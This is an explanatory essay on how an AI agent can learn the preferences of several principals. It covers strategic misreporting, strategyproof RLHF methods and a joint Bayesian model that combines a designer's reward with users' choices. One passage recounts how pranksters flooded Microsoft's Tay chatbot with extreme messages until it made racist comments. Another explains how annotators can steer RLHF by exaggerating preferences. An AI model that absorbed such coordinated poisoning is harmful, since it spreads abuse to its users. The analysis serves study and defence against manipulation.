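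The method requires Ben to know or guess what Chloe will demonstrate. Also, when his target is out of reach, the nearest feature counts aren't necessarily the ones he values most, because the squared distance treats every feature alike. In a July 2020 version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues therefore describe their solver as a heuristic that finds an approximate best response. They tried it on a five-by-six grid with three features and 40 steps, where the strategic person had weights of (0.9, 1, 0). Her honest demonstration was best against someone with weights (1, 0, 0), but the solver found a dishonest one that served her better against someone with weights (0, 0, 1).

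### Demonstrations with consequences

A demonstration is often real work, and the demonstrator has to live with the result. If Ben demonstrates by booking his own trips, each daytime flight he takes for show costs him money. Fickinger and colleagues represent this by having each person maximise

c Rᵢ(own demonstration) + expected Rᵢ(agent's trajectory),

where c is the weight that the person puts on the direct consequences of the demonstration. Gibbard's theorem no longer applies when c is large enough, because lying has a price.

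Their bound assumes that the reward at each step is a whole number from 0 to M. They state that every procedure is straightforward if c > M. This is true for a task with one step, because a principal who gives a false demonstration loses at least c and gains at most M. Over T steps, however, a principal who lies may still lose as little as c but gain as much as T × M from the agent's whole trajectory. The safe condition is therefore c > T × M.

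A contrived procedure shows that the extra factor matters. Suppose Ben values a daytime flight at 1 and a night flight at 0, there are ten trips, and c = 2. If Chloe's first flight is overnight, the agent responds to ten daytime flights from Ben with ten night flights, and to nine with ten daytime flights. If her first flight is in the daytime, the agent swaps these responses. Giving up one daytime flight loses Ben 2 but gains him 10 when Chloe's first flight is overnight, so he has no strategy that is always best, although c is twice M. Even the corrected bound ensures only that people demonstrate one of their true favourites, so someone with two equally good favourites can still choose between them strategically.

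For rewards that aren't whole numbers, Fickinger and colleagues replace M with M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. The same difficulty arises over several steps, because the relevant gap is then between the best and second-best total rewards. That gap can be tiny, which makes the weight needed to guarantee honesty enormous.

Smaller weights still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters, three alternatives, plurality voting with random tie-breaks, and utilities that sum to 1. Suppose Ben values the hotels at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other two voters choose his second and third favourites. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to him, while a vote for his second favourite wins him 0.4. Now suppose he must also spend a night in whichever hotel he votes for, with c = 1. Honesty is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and lying 0.4 +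 0.4 = 0.8, so he votes honestly. Across all possible utilities, the manipulable share falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The July version words this result differently, but a direct calculation gives these figures.)

People in the remaining ninth like their second choice almost as much as their first, so they lose little by lying, and the lie may also do little harm. Ben values the beach hotel at 1 and the midway hotel at 0.9, so he might well vote for midway to keep the museum hotel from winning. Midway is the best compromise for him and Chloe.

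The July version replaces trajectories with a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose among fixed options and collect the reward each time. The agent sees their choices but not their rewards, and then makes one choice of its own. If a person's favourite is worth R and leads the next option by Δ, any strategy that is honest less than a share h of the time is worse than full honesty once the number of turns exceeds

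R / [(1 − h)Δ].

With R = 0.6 and Δ = 0.2, six turns are enough to keep Ben honest at least half the time, so his most frequent choice reveals his favourite. Thirty turns keep him honest at least 90 per cent of the time. These figures assume that his choices influence only one later action. If the agent will act a thousand times on what it learns, Ben needs about a thousand times as many turns. Most AI systems act far more often than any one person demonstrates, so consequences alone will seldom keep people honest.

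In the December gridworld, the strategic demonstrator became honest when c was above about 100, and total welfare rose significantly. The program that computed her response weighed her reward against a squared distance in feature counts, so the threshold depends on the units of both and means little in other settings.

### Learning more than people's favourites

Even honest demonstrations show only people's favourites, and the July version proves that an agent with several principals can therefore lose value in proportion to the time it acts. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the agent works with each person in turn:

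1. In each round, every person picks an action. The agent carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before.
2. An action picked for the first time in round t earns 1/t points.
3. After each round there is a small chance that the agent stops and chooses at random. Over all the rounds, this chance adds up to one half.
4. If it reaches the end, it chooses an action with probability proportional to its points.

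People who prefer rewards sooner will choose options in order of preference, so the agent learns their full rankings. The last step is equivalent to picking a person at random and then drawing an option from their ranking, with higher-ranked options more likely. This makes it one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem permits.

With m alternatives, the distortion is at most of order √(m log m). For 100 alternatives, this bound is about 21 times a constant that the result doesn't specify. In the three-hotel example, the procedure selects the midway hotel only 30 per cent of the time, and the expected total value is 1.24, compared with 1.8 for always booking the midway hotel. The agent loses a good deal of value because it uses only the order of people's preferences and often ignores even that.

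### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use Tay as their real-world example. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it, and in less than 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The pranksters knew that the system was learning from them, and they wanted something different from what Microsoft and most other users wanted. They sent a very large number of extreme messages, which, like Ben's $10, were an attempt to pull a compromise towards one side.

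They argue that the problem wouldn't have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. That is plausible for the racist messages, but the penalty would come from employers and colleagues, whereas Ben's penalty comes from his own dislike of the flight he has to take. Using work accounts would also discourage honest but unpopular opinions. It would do less about people who send many messages, which a limit on each person's influence would address more directly.

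### Strategic annotators

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem for people who compare answers. Each of k annotators has a linear reward and may answer as if it were a different one. They prove that two existing methods, one based on average welfare and the other MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. With the first, a single strategic annotator can almost completely ruin the result by overstating a preference about something that nobody cares about. For example, suppose no traveller minds what colour a plane is, but the only blue plane flies by day. Ben can push for the day flight by saying that he loves blue planes, without mentioning that he wants to avoid flying at night.

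Strategyproofness can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For example, 100 travellers might each have a different favourite hotel, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise hotel is worth 0.99 to everyone. Drawing a name and choosing that traveller's favourite is strategyproof, but it gives an average value of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the compromise.

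Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It then allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst case. If three people report penalties of $0, $1 and $3, the median is $1, and it stays at $1 if the third person claims $10 instead. The average would rise from $1.33 to $3.67, enough to change the decision on a booking that saves $2. With only two travellers, the usual median is the average, so this method wouldn't protect Chloe from Ben's misreporting.

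The guarantee requires that the agent can set every feature independently of the others. This fails for flights, since a cheap, nonstop daytime flight may not exist. Where the assumption holds, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/q), for d features and q comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Those comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie could bring about, not only the best one.

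The loss in welfare has two parts, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/q). Adding annotators (k) reduces the first part and increases the second, unless the number of comparisons from each annotator (q) grows faster than k². The first part also relies on the median being close to the mean, which isn't true in the example of the students and the Pell Grant, where most people lose a little and a minority gains a lot. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, so its performance with real annotators is still unknown.

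### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a larger set of strategyproof procedures for a narrower problem. A deployed model repeatedly chooses between two answers, and each person's utility is linear in the answers' features. These procedures settle each question by a vote in which extra support for an answer never makes it less likely. Lying about one question can't help a person with another, and the strength of a preference doesn't count, so exaggeration gains nothing. Gibbard's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it applies when people may rank the possible outcomes in any way, whereas here each person's total utility is a sum over separate two-way choices.

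Drawing a random person to decide each question is a special case. The developer needn't store a model for every person, because one model that answers with suitable probabilities can have the same expected effect, exactly or to any desired accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from letting randomly drawn people decide has no upper limit when a majority's weak preference can override a minority's very strong one. They also calculate the loss for preferences fitted to four sets of real choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

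| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are substantial but far smaller than the worst case, and they are larger where people disagree more. They measure how much welfare the procedure loses when everyone is honest. Nobody in these datasets had a reason to manipulate this procedure, so the results don't show how much welfare it would preserve by preventing lies.

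Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if annotators never choose by accident and the questions in training match those in deployment. This is compatible with the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two papers assume different uses of the learned reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model reproduces how often annotators chose each answer, while Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the agent looks for the policy with the highest learned reward, so a small change in that reward can change everything the agent does. Ordinary annotators, whose choices are noisy, can manipulate even the model that reproduces frequencies. Someone who slightly prefers an answer would honestly choose it perhaps 60 per cent of the time, and can give it more weight by choosing it every time.

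### Checking reports against facts

Some feedback concerns facts that a platform can check later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report, for example, how likely it is that a road is congested. Road sensors later reveal the answer, and the platform gives more weight to workers who were accurate. They prove that workers then do best by reporting honestly, and that the total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate worker grows only as the square root of time. With the median, or with a standard method that estimates workers' reliability from their reports, this extra loss can grow in proportion to time. They also report improvements in experiments on fine-tuning language models.

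No sensor can measure whether avoiding night flights is really worth $10 to Ben. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward truthful answers to subjective questions like this one, where no fact is available to check. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### When to worry, and what to look for

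Misreporting is most likely when people care about the result, understand how the agent combines reports, and each have a noticeable influence. Two colleagues who share a flight every week meet all three conditions. A paid annotator who never uses the finished model has less reason to steer it, unless she wants to spread a political view. She may still lie for other reasons. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of workers on Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions, for instance about their experience or their devices, to get better-paid tasks. The theorems about steering show that people can gain by lying, but they don't establish how often annotators do it.

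A developer who keeps each person's reports separate can look for several signs:

- **Reports at the limit.** Many people choose the strongest answer that the form allows.
- **Too few mistakes.** An honest person wavers when two options are nearly equal. Someone who is exaggerating picks the same side every time.
- **Different choices when it counts.** Ben claims a $10 penalty but takes night flights that save him $5 when he travels alone.
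- **Reactions to other people.** His demonstrations include fewer night flights whenever Chloe's include more. Feature matching rewards exactly this pattern.
- **Buried rivals.** He ranks the strongest competitor to his favourite below options that he would never choose himself.
- **Odd features.** A large weight on the colour of the plane has no effect on his own bookings.

Each sign also has innocent explanations. Ben may have started a medicine that makes night flights miserable, or he may be unusually decisive. The agent can't tell from Ben's reports alone whether his $10 is true, so the most useful evidence is how he chooses when he alone bears the cost. A developer can also change what people know, for example by hiding the other reports from a randomly chosen half of them. If the answers differ between the two halves, some people are responding to one another, though they may be conforming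 rather than scheming.

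## Inferring from the designer and the principals together

Alice's written reward and the travellers' own choices are both evidence of what Ben and Chloe want, so an agent that serves them should be able to use both. No published system appears to do this. The model described here combines published parts, and nobody appears to have tested the combination.

The closest of those parts is a framework for combining different kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a robot behaviour, and people tend to choose options whose behaviour they value. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than carry on. Applied to a designer who chooses one reward over the others she could have written, this is the IRD observation model. Because all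 these kinds of feedback have the same form, the agent can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each. In one case study, Jeon and colleagues combined a specified reward with comparisons and an improved version of the robot's path.

But all of that evidence concerns a single reward function. Jeon and colleagues point out that it is not clear how a designer's objectives relate to an end user's. The agent needs some account of that relationship before it can use Alice's reward to learn about Ben and Chloe.

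### What the designer's reward represents

Researchers on recommender systems have long dealt with platforms whose interests differ from their users'. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017), in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, distinguish three kinds of platform. A neutral platform gains nothing from making one recommendation rather than another. A platform with an aggregate interest might favour high-margin products, and one with a targeted aim might want equally qualified men and women to see similar jobs. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) instead uses "aggregate" for a platform whose utility depends only on what its users get, and "targeted" for one that steers recommendations for profit. A booking agent has to distinguish the two meanings of "aggregate", because a reward written for profit gives little evidence of what the travellers want.

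Alice's reward may be her estimate of what is best for Ben and Chloe together. This is plausible if she interviewed them, gains nothing from either booking, and revises the reward when they complain. Muslimani and colleagues report that in real applications, a domain expert typically expresses preferences and a practitioner turns them into a reward. Their agreement score can help check whether Alice's reward is such an estimate, because a reward meant to serve the travellers should rank bookings much as the travellers' combined preferences would. In the model, Alice's reward is then evidence about the aggregate of Ben and Chloe's utilities.

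Alternatively, Alice may have written down what she or her employer wants. A commission would support this reading, as would a reward that stays the same however much the travellers object. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022) reports that many platforms seek engagement even when it harms the people who create or view the content. Fickinger and colleagues find a milder conflict in Tay, whose creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person while its users mainly wanted entertainment. The model then treats Alice as another interested party. IRD infers her objective from her reward, while the probabilities for Ben and Chloe are still based on their own choices.

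Somebody must then decide how much Alice's interests count, if at all. *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (2019) treats the right balance between user and system as an open question. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) limits each party's influence over a language model according to an assigned importance weight. The parties are objectives rather than people, and the method enforces a balance that the user has already chosen by setting the weights.

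The reward can also express limits that Alice has the authority to set. Evidence for this would be a law or company policy that applies whatever the travellers prefer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write such a problem as

maximise a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ over the actions that the policy allows,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is her weight. In one of their examples, a chief executive halts the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue, and the agent must follow the executive. If Alice's company caps fares at $7, the $8 daytime flight is no longer an option. The agent has to book the overnight flight under any welfare function, and it has learned nothing about whether Ben minds.

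Yang and colleagues fix the weights and permissions in advance and leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work. Even so, the priorities of the 26 language models they tested often shifted when users' objectives conflicted. A limit can also be badly written. If every nonstop flight cost less than $7 when Alice set the cap, she may not have intended it to force anyone onto a night flight. The agent should infer the intended limit from the cases she considered.

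One reward can serve several of these purposes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement as user behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A weight on clicks could therefore reflect an estimate of users' welfare, a business interest, or both. The agent should ask what each term in the reward is for and keep some probability on each interpretation it can't rule out.

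### The joint posterior

Suppose Alice's reward is her estimate of the travellers' welfare. Let wᵢ be the weights in principal i's objective, Dᵢ the data about that principal, v the reward Alice wrote, and M her design context. The joint posterior is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ, v, M) ∝ P(w₁, …, wₙ) × P(D₁ | w₁) × … × P(Dₙ | wₙ) × P(v | w₁, …, wₙ, M).

The first factor is the prior. The next n factors are the likelihoods of the principals' own data, each with its own model of how that person chooses. The last is the IRD likelihood from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, evaluated at the aggregate instead of at one person's objective:

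P(v | w₁, …, wₙ, M) = exp(β W(v)) / Σᵤ exp(β W(u)).

Here W(u) is the social welfare of the behaviour that reward u produces in the design context, and β describes how reliably Alice chooses a reward that serves it. If welfare is a weighted sum, then

W(u) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ)·μ(u),

so the last factor is the ordinary IRD likelihood with the weighted sum of everyone's objectives as the candidate. The usual approximations then still apply. If welfare is the minimum, there may be no single set of weights that gives the same values, and the agent has to calculate each person's utility before taking the lowest.

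In the flight example, Ben chose the daytime flight and Chloe chose the overnight one, which gave a probability of 0.86 that Ben has a $3 penalty for flying at night and 0.23 that Chloe does. Suppose Alice could write a reward that books the $6 overnight flight or one that books the $8 daytime flight, and that she wrote the first with the travellers' average in mind and β = 1.

| Ben's penalty | Chloe's penalty | Probability before | Average value, overnight | Chance that Alice picks overnight | Probability after |
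|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | 0.20 | −9 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| $3 | $0 | 0.66 | −7.5 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| $0 | $3 | 0.03 | −7.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| $0 | $0 | 0.11 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Adding the rows in which each traveller has the penalty gives a probability of about 0.80 for Ben and 0.13 for Chloe. The change is small because the most likely combination, in which only Ben minds, already made Alice's choice fairly probable.

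The two travellers' probabilities now also depend on each other. If Ben confirmed that he has no penalty, Chloe's probability would rise from 0.13 to 0.18, because the agent would have less reason to doubt that she minds. An agent that stores a separate posterior for each person cannot make this update.

The overnight flight is now worth −8.40 to Ben and −6.39 to Chloe, an average of −7.40. The daytime flight is worth −8 to both. The overnight flight still has the higher average and the daytime flight still has the higher minimum, so learning more about the travellers has not settled which rule to use.

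### Utilities and weights

We can't tell from Alice's reward alone what each person wants and how much weight she gives them. With equal weights, a $3 penalty for Ben and none for Chloe give an average penalty of $1.50. The average is the same if Ben's penalty is $6 with a weight of one quarter, or $2 with a weight of three quarters. It also stays the same if Ben and Chloe swap preferences under equal weights. If the travellers agree about everything else, any reward Alice could write has the same probability under all these combinations in every design context, so more rewards from her would not help.

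The travellers' own choices can break the tie. Once the agent knows that Ben's penalty is $3 and Chloe's is $0, it can learn Alice's weights by varying the fare difference. Alice would pay up to $1.50 extra per ticket for the daytime flight if she weights Ben and Chloe equally, and up to $2 if she gives Ben two thirds of the weight. Offering her a pair of flights that differ by $1.75 would therefore distinguish between these two weightings.

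Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study this half of the problem in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. They take people's utilities as given and learn the rule behind a policy maker's decisions, assuming that it is a power mean, a family that includes the average and has the minimum as a limiting case. They prove that the number of examples required grows only polynomially, even when the policy maker's judgements are noisy. The joint model is harder to fit because it must also infer the utilities.

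Alice's choice of the overnight reward is some evidence about her rule. Given the travellers' earlier probabilities, the chance of that choice was 0.58 if she was maximising the average and 0.33 if she was maximising the minimum, which favours the average by 1.7 to 1. If she had been maximising the minimum, the travellers' probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.19, so a wrong assumption about her rule also distorts what the agent learns about the travellers.

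Knowing Alice's rule for certain wouldn't show that it was the right one. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates the statistical task of learning people's preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. Alice's rule is a reasonable default if the travellers gave her the job of choosing it. If they didn't, Ben can object to being outvoted even if he accepts every probability in the table.

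### Counting the same evidence twice

The joint posterior multiplies Alice's likelihood by the travellers' likelihoods. This is correct only if her reward is independent of their data given everyone's objectives. The assumption fails if she wrote the reward after looking at the two choices the agent has already used. Her reward then contains no further information about the travellers, and their probabilities should stay at 0.86 and 0.23.

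The error grows if Alice writes rewards for five similar trips, all based on those two choices. Treating the five as independent lowers Ben's probability to 0.51 and Chloe's to 0.03. The overnight flight is then worth −7.52 to Ben, so the agent books it even under the minimum rule. The agent would conclude that the average and minimum rules agree, although nobody has learned anything new about Ben.

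To avoid this, the agent needs to know what Alice had seen. If she relied only on data that the agent also has, the agent should leave out the last factor. If she also talked to Ben about his sleep, the agent can model how that conversation might have changed her reward. A rougher approach is to raise her likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half gives 0.83 for Ben and 0.17 for Chloe, but the right power depends on how much her information overlaps with the agent's, which is usually a matter of judgement.

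Overlap can also arise when the designer influences the principals' choices. If Alice's software lists overnight flights first, some of the travellers' bookings will reflect her ordering as well as their preferences. The agent should therefore record which options people saw and in what order.

One warning sign is that the agent could have predicted Alice's rewards almost perfectly from the travellers' data. Another is that adding her rewards makes the posterior much narrower but no better at predicting held-out choices.

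### People the designer never considered

A designer can overlook a group of people she is serving, just as Rob's training maps left out lava. Suppose Dev joins Ben and Chloe on the flight. The agent has no data about him, so it gives him a 0.5 probability of having the $3 penalty. Alice wrote her reward before she knew he was coming, so it should not change that figure. But if the agent assumes that she averaged over all three travellers, it treats her ignorance of Dev as evidence that he likes night flights. His probability of having the penalty drops to 0.41, and after five such rewards it is 0.18.

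The agent should therefore apply Alice's likelihood only to the people she considered. This keeps Dev's probability at 50 per cent, but gives the agent no information about what he wants. An automatic check can catch the mistake, because the posterior for someone who has supplied no data should rarely differ much from the prior. If Dev's does, a developer should ask whether Alice had him in mind.

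*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) recommends first identifying the stakeholders in a recommender system and then finding out what they value, a step it says developers sometimes neglect. The list should include people who will never use the system. For a booking agent, one might be the colleague who has to collect Ben from the airport at five in the morning.

Research on incomplete contracts suggests that laws and social norms are another source of information about missing people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a specified reward with a contract that can't cover every situation. They imagine a worker whose contract pays her for carrying boxes and doesn't mention the vase that later appears in her path. She walks round it because laws and social norms fill the gap in the contract, and she knows other people would blame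 her for breaking it.

They argue that an AI system will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. "Never break a vase" would be too simple, since nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. The agent also can't learn this just by adding up individual preferences, because a norm arises from how people respond to one another. For Dev, a norm such as "don't put someone on a night flight without asking" would be a sensible default. The proposal is still far from a working method, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored.

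Designers sometimes leave things out of a reward deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economic argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, which might lead them to neglect creative problem-solving because it is harder to measure. Alice might also leave out a measure that would distort the bookings, or plan to fill a gap once she knows more. In those cases the agent should ask about the omission, since what she left out may matter a great deal to her.

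### Incomparable scales

The calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally to Ben and Chloe, and that Alice thinks so too. Suppose Alice instead counts each of Ben's dollars as two of Chloe's because he earns less. If only Ben minds night flights, the two flights then have the same weighted value, and Alice is equally likely to pick either. Her choice of the overnight reward is therefore stronger evidence that Ben doesn't mind. The probability of minding night flights should be 0.76 for Ben and 0.16 for Chloe, rather than 0.80 and 0.13.

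The problem is worse if the data use different units, such as when Ben rates flights from 0 to 10 and Chloe states prices. The agent can test for this by rescaling one person's utilities within a plausible range and recalculating both the posterior and the booking. If the booking changes, it depends on a comparison between people that the data don't support. Someone then has to openly justify the exchange rate between their utilities or choose a rule that doesn't require one.

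### A designer with other interests

Suppose Alice earns a $2 commission on the overnight flight. If she cares only about that, she picks the overnight reward with probability 0.88. If she cares about the travellers' average, the probability is 0.58. An agent that began with even odds between these explanations gives the second a 40 per cent probability after seeing her pick the overnight reward. Averaging over both explanations gives Ben a probability of 0.84 and Chloe 0.19, so Alice's reward has less influence than it would if the agent trusted her motives.

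The agent can't learn much about Alice's motives from a single choice, so it should compare trips that carry a commission with similar trips that don't. If she favours overnight flights only when she earns something from them, the commission is the better explanation. If she favours them equally on both kinds of trip, she may believe the travellers don't mind. The agent should also be suspicious of errors that consistently benefit the designer, since honest mistakes would sometimes cost her money.

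Parts of Alice's reward can still be useful despite her conflict of interest. For example, an engagement-based platform needs users to return, so its reward probably contains some information about what they like. The agent could model Alice as maximising a mixture of the commission and the travellers' welfare, but it would then have to learn another unknown weight, which it couldn't separate from the others using her reward alone.

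### A combined procedure

A developer could join the two kinds of inference as follows:

1. List everyone the agent's actions will affect, and mark the people the designer considered.
2. Ask the designer what each term of her reward is for. Check her answer against who pays her, what rules she must enforce, and how she responds to complaints.
3. Record where her information came from, including the people she consulted and the choices she saw.
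4. Apply any legitimate limits. If a limit has an odd effect in a new case, check what it was meant to prevent.
5. Infer each principal's objective from that person's own data, and keep the records separate. If one person's sources contradict each other, widen the distribution with a method such as MIRD.
6. Choose a common scale and a welfare function with the people entitled to decide, preferably before anyone knows which option they favour. If no one has settled the matter, keep a short list of defensible rules.
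7. Add the designer's reward as evidence about the aggregate, but only for terms that estimate welfare, people she considered, and information the agent hasn't already counted.
8. Find the best action under each remaining reading of her reward and each welfare function on the list. If they all recommend the same action, take it.
9. If they differ, look for a person whose answer could change the decision and would be worth the interruption. If that person could gain by exaggerating, give more weight to choices whose costs she bears.
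10. If no factual answer would settle the matter, defer to someone with the authority to choose.

The welfare function affects whom the agent should ask. With the probabilities from the joint calculation, an agent that maximises the average gains nothing from asking Ben, because it would book the overnight flight whether he minded or not. A perfectly reliable answer from Chloe is worth about 8 cents per traveller, because the agent would switch to the daytime flight if she minded. An agent that maximises the lower expected utility should ask Ben instead. It would book the daytime flight whatever Chloe said, but would switch to the overnight one if Ben said he didn't mind night flights.

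Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain, and note that the agent could also account for the time and effort each type takes. In their tests, demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons later. An agent that used information gain to choose between asking Ben and asking Chloe would ask Ben under either welfare function, because his answer is harder to predict. Asking him makes sense if the agent will book many different trips for him, but it wastes his time if this is the only decision and the welfare function is the average.

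Deferring raises the question of who should decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic result in which the right to decide cases that a contract doesn't cover goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint profit. That makes sense in a business partnership, but a traveller's claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on how much profit she generates. Ben and Chloe could choose the rule together or accept a travel manager's decision. If neither is possible before the fare expires, the agent needs a default that Ben and Chloe agreed to in advance.

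The person who decides also needs the relevant facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. A manager who approves "welfare function 2" without seeing its effects has little real authority. The agent should show her both flights, how each would affect Ben and Chloe, and how uncertain its predictions of those effects are.

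### Testing the joint model

The joint model is worth the extra complexity only if it does better than both of its parts. The flight example gives a first idea of when that might happen. Suppose each traveller is equally likely to have a penalty of $0 or $3 and makes one choice with β = 1. Alice makes one choice based on their true average, and the agent then books the flight with the higher average value. The table shows the expected regret in dollars per traveller.

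| Alice's β | Travellers' choices only | Alice's reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.221 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

When β is 1, Alice's reward never changes the booking. When β is 3, the agent always books whatever her reward would book, so the travellers' choices add nothing. Combining the sources helps only when β is 2. The agent then books whatever Alice's reward would book, unless that is the daytime flight and both travellers chose the overnight one, in which case it books the overnight flight. An experiment should therefore include cases where the two sources are about equally informative. Otherwise the joint model could work perfectly and still show no advantage over the better source.

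A suitable experiment would use groups of one designer and three travellers. The researchers would give each traveller a private table of payments for different kinds of flight and pay her according to what the agent books. They would then know the travellers' true utilities on a common scale. Each traveller would make a few choices, and the designer would write rewards for several pairs of flights.

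The researchers would vary three things between groups:

- **The designer's incentives.** Some designers earn more when the travellers' total payment rises. Some earn a commission on certain flights. Others must enforce a spending limit.
- **The designer's information.** Some talk to the travellers privately. Others see only the choices that the agent also sees.
- **The people she knows about.** Some designers know about all three travellers, and others know about only two.

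Four versions of the agent would then book the same new trips. One would use only the travellers' choices, and another only the rewards the designers specified. The third, a simple joint version, would use both and assume that every designer is estimating everyone's welfare from independent information. The fourth would follow the full procedure, using the records of who knew what and how each designer was paid. All four would use the same prior, planner and welfare function, and the researchers would estimate each person's β from separate practice trips.

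The main outcome should be regret on the new trips, calculated once for the average and once for the minimum. The researchers should also check the agent's probabilities for each traveller, since a good average can hide a serious mistake about one person. About 80 per cent of the penalties to which the agent gives an 80 per cent probability should be real. The designer's time matters too, because twenty minutes of it might be better spent asking the travellers more questions.

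Both versions of the joint model should beat each source alone when a well-motivated designer has private information about all the travellers. When she has seen only the travellers' choices, the full procedure should do no better than those choices alone, and the simple version should become overconfident. The simple version should also misjudge the traveller the designer didn't know about, and do badly when she earns a commission. If the full procedure can't beat the better single source even in the favourable first case, developers should use that source and avoid the extra assumptions.

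Payment tables would test the inference but not whether designers understand what people really want. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes that recommender systems learn complex values directly from their stakeholders, and there is no table to check such values against. A second experiment could use real travel preferences and measure how well each version predicts the choices travellers later make with their own money. It could follow the design of Muslimani and colleagues' study, but with real principals instead of a simulated expert and far more participants.
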